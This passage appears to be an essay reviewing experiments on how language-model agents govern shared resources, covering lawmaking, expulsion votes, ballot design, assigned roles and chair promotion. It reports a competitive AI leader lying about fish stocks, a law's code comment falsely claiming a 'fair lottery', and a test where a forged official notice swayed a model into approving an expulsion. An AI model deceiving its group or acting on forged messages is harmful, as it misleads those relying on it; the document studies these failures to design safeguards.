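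Access to the true figures gives a leader an ability it can misuse. One competitive leader correctly reported that the agents had tried to take 144 tons of fish from a lake that held 100. It then claimed that the fish had doubled to 200 tons before anyone fished, which would have left 56, but the lake was empty. An institution could prevent this deception by publishing the figures directly.

Influence over the discussion depended little on holding office. Faulkner and colleagues counted how often agents mentioned one another or chose one another to speak next. In groups with one candidate of each type, they found no statistically significant difference in influence between prosocial and competitive candidates, although voters almost always rejected the competitive ones. In groups with two individualistic candidates and one prosocial candidate, the individualistic candidates scored higher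 on a measure that gives more weight to mentions by influential agents.

Monthly elections make a separate removal procedure less important, since a bad leader's term soon ends. However, the agents can empty the lake within a single term, so an institution that relies on elections alone to remove bad leaders would also need a limit on each month's catch.

### Laws that agents write as code

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* by Gregory Rehm gives the agents control over the catch. Its version of the fishery, GovSim-SelfGovern, has five agents and lasts up to 12 rounds. The remaining fish double after each round, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and can draw on savings if it catches fewer. If its savings run out, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

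The agents make laws in five steps:

1. After fishing, they discuss possible rules. Each agent may then propose one, written as a short program in Python.
2. The system runs the program on a copy of the fishery. If the law breaks a basic constraint, its author can revise it up to twice.
3. The agents see a one-sentence summary of each valid law and a list of what it would change immediately.
4. A majority vote enacts the law.
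5. The system runs the law at the start of every later round until the agents amend or repeal it.

A law can limit catches, change the penalty for exceeding a limit, move savings among agents and a common treasury, and expel members. By default, the system takes back everything an agent catches above its limit. An expelled agent can no longer fish. The agents exercise institutional power when they vote, and the software gives their decisions physical effect within the simulation. A former head could not use a password to evade a law here, the way Ana could at the reservoir.

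The agents can't change the constraints on lawmaking. A law can't create resources, set a catch limit that would itself cause starvation, or expel everyone. These limits serve as constitutional rules, and the system enforces them by rejecting a proposal that violates them or correcting its effects.

Rehm tested eight models from four companies, with five runs of each model in each condition. The lake's capacity stayed at 100 in the abundant condition. In the other two, it fell to 65 or 56. At 56, the lake can supply 28 units per round, which is enough for four agents but not for five. The main measure was the share of runs that reached the end without anyone starving:

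| Condition | No lawmaking | Laws by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough for five agents | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five agents | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement under abundance is promising but uncertain. Rehm matched each run with lawmaking to one without it. In 12 pairs, only the run with lawmaking succeeded, and in three, only the run without it did. Alone, this comparison has a p-value of 0.035, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But Rehm made six such comparisons, which increases the chance that one will look significant by accident. Correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.211.

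The effect also differed between models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of successful runs rose from zero to four out of five. With Mistral Small 4, it fell from three to one out of five.

Expulsion doesn't count as starvation on this measure, so a run in which the group expelled four of its five agents and the last one survived would count as a success.

### Why laws did not prevent starvation

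When food was too scarce, the agents proposed many expulsions but rarely approved them. Across all three conditions, laws that would immediately expel someone made up 16.9% of proposals. Only 1.6% of those laws passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits.

The voters had reasonable objections to some of these laws. Removing one agent is enough if the lake is full, but of the 118 laws proposed under severe scarcity that would have expelled someone immediately, 91 would have expelled at least two. Only one of those 91 passed. It expelled four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. The remaining agent survived to the end. The law ranked agents by how long they had been in the game, although a comment in its code said it chose the survivors by "fair lottery".

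Agents often opposed laws they had written when those laws would expel them. They usually wrote a general rule and learned whom it would expel only when the system tested it. In votes under severe scarcity without extended reasoning, agents supported their own law 66% of the time if it expelled only others and 19% of the time if it expelled them.

Rehm tried three changes in the severe condition, each in 40 runs:

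| Change | Runs without starvation | How the successful runs avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning before proposals and decisions | 27.5% | all 11 reduced the membership |
| A treasury that starts with 100 units | 27.5% | ten kept all five agents, and one expelled a member |
| One agent can enact laws without a majority | 15.0% | not reported in the same detail |

The agent in the last condition is a dictator, since its laws take effect without the others' consent and the system blocks any law that would expel it. All 32 expulsion laws in this condition took effect, compared with 5 of 147 under ordinary majority voting. Even so, the increase in successful runs from 2.5% to 15.0% was not statistically significant. Qwen 3.5 122B produced four of the six successful runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the other two.

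This condition doesn't show what concentrated power alone would achieve. Dictators enacted 3.3 laws per run on average, slightly fewer than majorities did, while agents with extended reasoning enacted 10.6 laws. Rehm notes that a dictator with extended reasoning would be a better test. The dictator also differs from an elected head because nobody chose it and the members can't replace it.

### How the ballot affected votes on expulsion

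The agents were more willing to pass an expulsion law if it would take effect only in a future crisis. Such a law might work like this:

`if stock ≤ T: remove every member whose last catch plus savings is below 7`

Suppose the lake holds 40 units and T is 10. The test run removes nobody, so the list of immediate effects contains no expulsion. If T is 44, the same law expels an agent at once, and the list gives the agent's name.

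To test whether this difference mattered, Rehm had the eight models vote on different versions of a law of this kind from an earlier run. The models cast 8% of their votes in favour when the law took effect immediately and the ballot named the victim, and 55% when the removal depended on a future shortage. These are shares of individual votes on a fixed situation, not of laws that a group passed.

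Rehm also tested a harmless version of each law, which protected the selected agent instead of expelling it. About 60% of voters supported this version when it took effect immediately, and 63% when it took effect later. Expelling rather than protecting the agent therefore reduced support by about 52 percentage points when the law took effect immediately, but by only 8 when it took effect later.

Two-thirds of those voting on the deferred law from a summary mentioned the expulsion when they explained their vote, so most had not overlooked it. When Rehm showed them the full program instead, four-fifths mentioned it. Support for the deferred law fell to 35%, but support for the immediate law also fell, to 4%.

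A further experiment separated the timing of the expulsion from the naming of the victim:

| | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate expulsion | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Deferred expulsion | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Deferral had a larger effect than leaving out the name. For deferred laws, the name mattered mainly when it was the voter's own. Support fell from 54% to 15% when the ballot named the voter, and from 56% to 51% when it named another agent.

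Some of the preference for deferral may be reasonable. A law that expels someone only if the stock falls to 10 may never expel anyone, whereas an immediate law certainly will. Across the experiment, agents enacted 66 expulsion laws whose tests had shown nobody being removed. A member was later expelled during the run in only 24 of those cases, compared with 28 of 31 for laws whose tests had shown a member being removed. The vote on a deferred law is therefore partly a vote on a milder policy, so the gap between 8% and 55% does not measure the effect of wording alone.

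### Designing a ballot on removal

These results suggest that a ballot should show what a law would do in the future as well as today. For a law that applies when stocks fall to 10, the system could run a second test at that level and list the agents the law would remove. It should also state that the list could change, since different agents might be short of food by then.

When the likely victims of an expulsion are named before the vote, they tend to vote in their own interest. Barring them from voting would be worse. For the law that expelled four of the five agents, it would have left only one voter, the agent that stood to benefit. It might be better to let the members vote on a general rule before anyone knows whom it will affect, and then require a separate decision before each expulsion. That decision could be limited to whether the rule's conditions hold, and the agent concerned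 could challenge the evidence.

Telling voters about procedural requirements does not ensure that they follow them. In another test, Rehm used a note on the ballot to tell voters that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. The proposed expulsion met none of these conditions. Support for expelling another agent fell from 50% to 22.5%, a larger fall than when a note warned that the expelled agent would not survive, but some voters still approved an expulsion that the note prohibited. A designer could rule out such expulsions by making the power to expel depend on the conditions, as with the power to declare an election result.

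The person or program that writes the ballot can also sway the result. With no added note, voters facing severe scarcity accepted their own expulsion 34% of the time. This rose to 91% with a note praising sacrifice for the community and fell to 2.5% with instructions to put their own survival first. The first note also included an endorsement of expulsion and a promised reward for sacrifice, so the appeal to duty does not explain the whole increase. A head should not be allowed to write the text that accompanies a vote on their own removal.

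False official messages are a related danger. In an exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would change Qwen 3.5 Flash's vote on an unnecessary expulsion. The most successful was a fake correction containing false claims of a food shortage, the victim's consent and guaranteed support after removal. The model approved the expulsion in 3 of 40 trials with a neutral message and in 37 with the fake correction. The system should therefore let voters verify that an official notice came from the officer with the power to issue it.

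An agent expelled from this fishery loses its livelihood, while a head removed from office can remain a member and keep its share of the resource. Voters who refuse to expel an agent might therefore still be willing to remove it from office. The agents in GovSim-SelfGovern never had that choice, because they had no head. In the condition with a dictator, expulsion was the only way to remove the dictator, and the system blocked it.

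The results on deferral may still apply to leadership. Members might find it easier to agree in advance that a head loses office after three missed deadlines than to vote against a particular head who has just missed one. This is only a hypothesis, since removing a head does not threaten its survival and the head is usually easy to identify. Neither fishery experiment tests an elected officer whose decisions bind the other members and whom they can remove.

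### Whether assigned roles help agents work together

Other experiments test whether groups of language models need assigned roles. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) compared several ways of dividing work on tasks such as planning a change to a company's security system. In a centralised group, one agent assigned roles to the others, which then worked at the same time. In a sequential group, agents worked in a fixed order. Each read the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or decided not to contribute. In a fully autonomous group, all the agents chose their roles at once, using only a record of earlier tasks.

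Another language model graded the work on a scale from 0.25 to 1. With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential groups scored 0.875, 14% more than the 0.767 of the centralised groups. With two other models, the difference was about 12%. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1-mini, sequential groups scored 0.724, 44% more than the 0.503 of fully autonomous groups.

The 14% advantage is not clear evidence against assigned roles, because agents in sequential groups also saw one another's finished work, while those with a coordinator worked in parallel and could not. Dochkina attributes much of the advantage to this information. Testing a group that worked in the same fixed order but with assigned roles would show how much the freedom to choose roles added. Working in sequence is also slower, because the time required grows with the number of agents.

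In a different test with eight agents, fixed roles helped a weaker model. GLM-5 scored 0.574 with fixed roles and 0.519 when its agents organised themselves, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.574 with fixed roles and 0.594 with self-organisation. Dochkina concludes that only a sufficiently capable model benefits from letting its agents choose their roles. But GLM-5 also did better in a sequential group than in a centralised one, so the best arrangement may depend as much on the procedure as on the model. All the tasks were artificial, and no people checked the grades.

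These roles are also different from offices. An agent that calls itself a security analyst gains no power that the others lack, and eight agents could use more than 5,000 role names without causing confusion about who was in charge. An auction, by contrast, could not let any bidder declare itself the auctioneer. Even in the sequential groups, the researcher fixed the order in which the agents worked, and they could not change it. The results favour flexibility about who does which task, but they provide little evidence about who should be able to make decisions for the group.

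### Promoting the top scorer to chair

Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, tested a role that does carry decision-making power, the chair of a team. Their teams answer questions by searching the web, reading documents or studying computer code. The chair receives each question, asks other agents for help and submits the only answer that counts. Between rounds of practice, agents improve their own instructions or memories, and the team can change its rules and add or remove roles.

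In the competitive condition, the agents see scores for their contributions, and the chair alone decides on changes to the team. After each round, the role with the highest score becomes chair unless there is a tie. The promotion takes effect without a vote or the outgoing chair's consent, so in institutional terms a unique top score counts as an appointment.

The results depended on which agent was promoted. One team had a strong model as its web searcher and weaker models in every other role, including the chair. With a training method called SkillOpt, competition made the web searcher the chair, and the team answered 74.2% of the questions correctly. Under the other conditions, a weaker model remained the chair, and the best result was 62.5%. In a document-reading task, competition promoted a weaker agent, and the team scored 15.1%, compared with 21.5% for a team that trained without any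 of the social arrangements.

The successful chair mostly worked alone rather than coordinating the others better. An average of 2.8 agents took part in each web-search session before training, but only 1.4 did after the promotion. The chair still did much better than the same model trained by itself, which scored 49.2%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned from its teammates during training and no longer needed them.

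Each team had only one training run per condition, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Competition also changed how agents shared notes and reviewed proposals, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of changing the chair. The comparison still shows a practical danger in leaving the final answer to whichever agent has held the office longest. If a weak chair relays every task to a stronger colleague, the team does extra work and may lose information in the handoff.

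Automatic promotion also makes it possible to replace a chair after every round. But it works only as well as the score it uses. A score based on visible activity could promote an agent that sends many messages and remove one that solves the problem with few. For a head that allocates water, the score would have to include fairness as well as competence.
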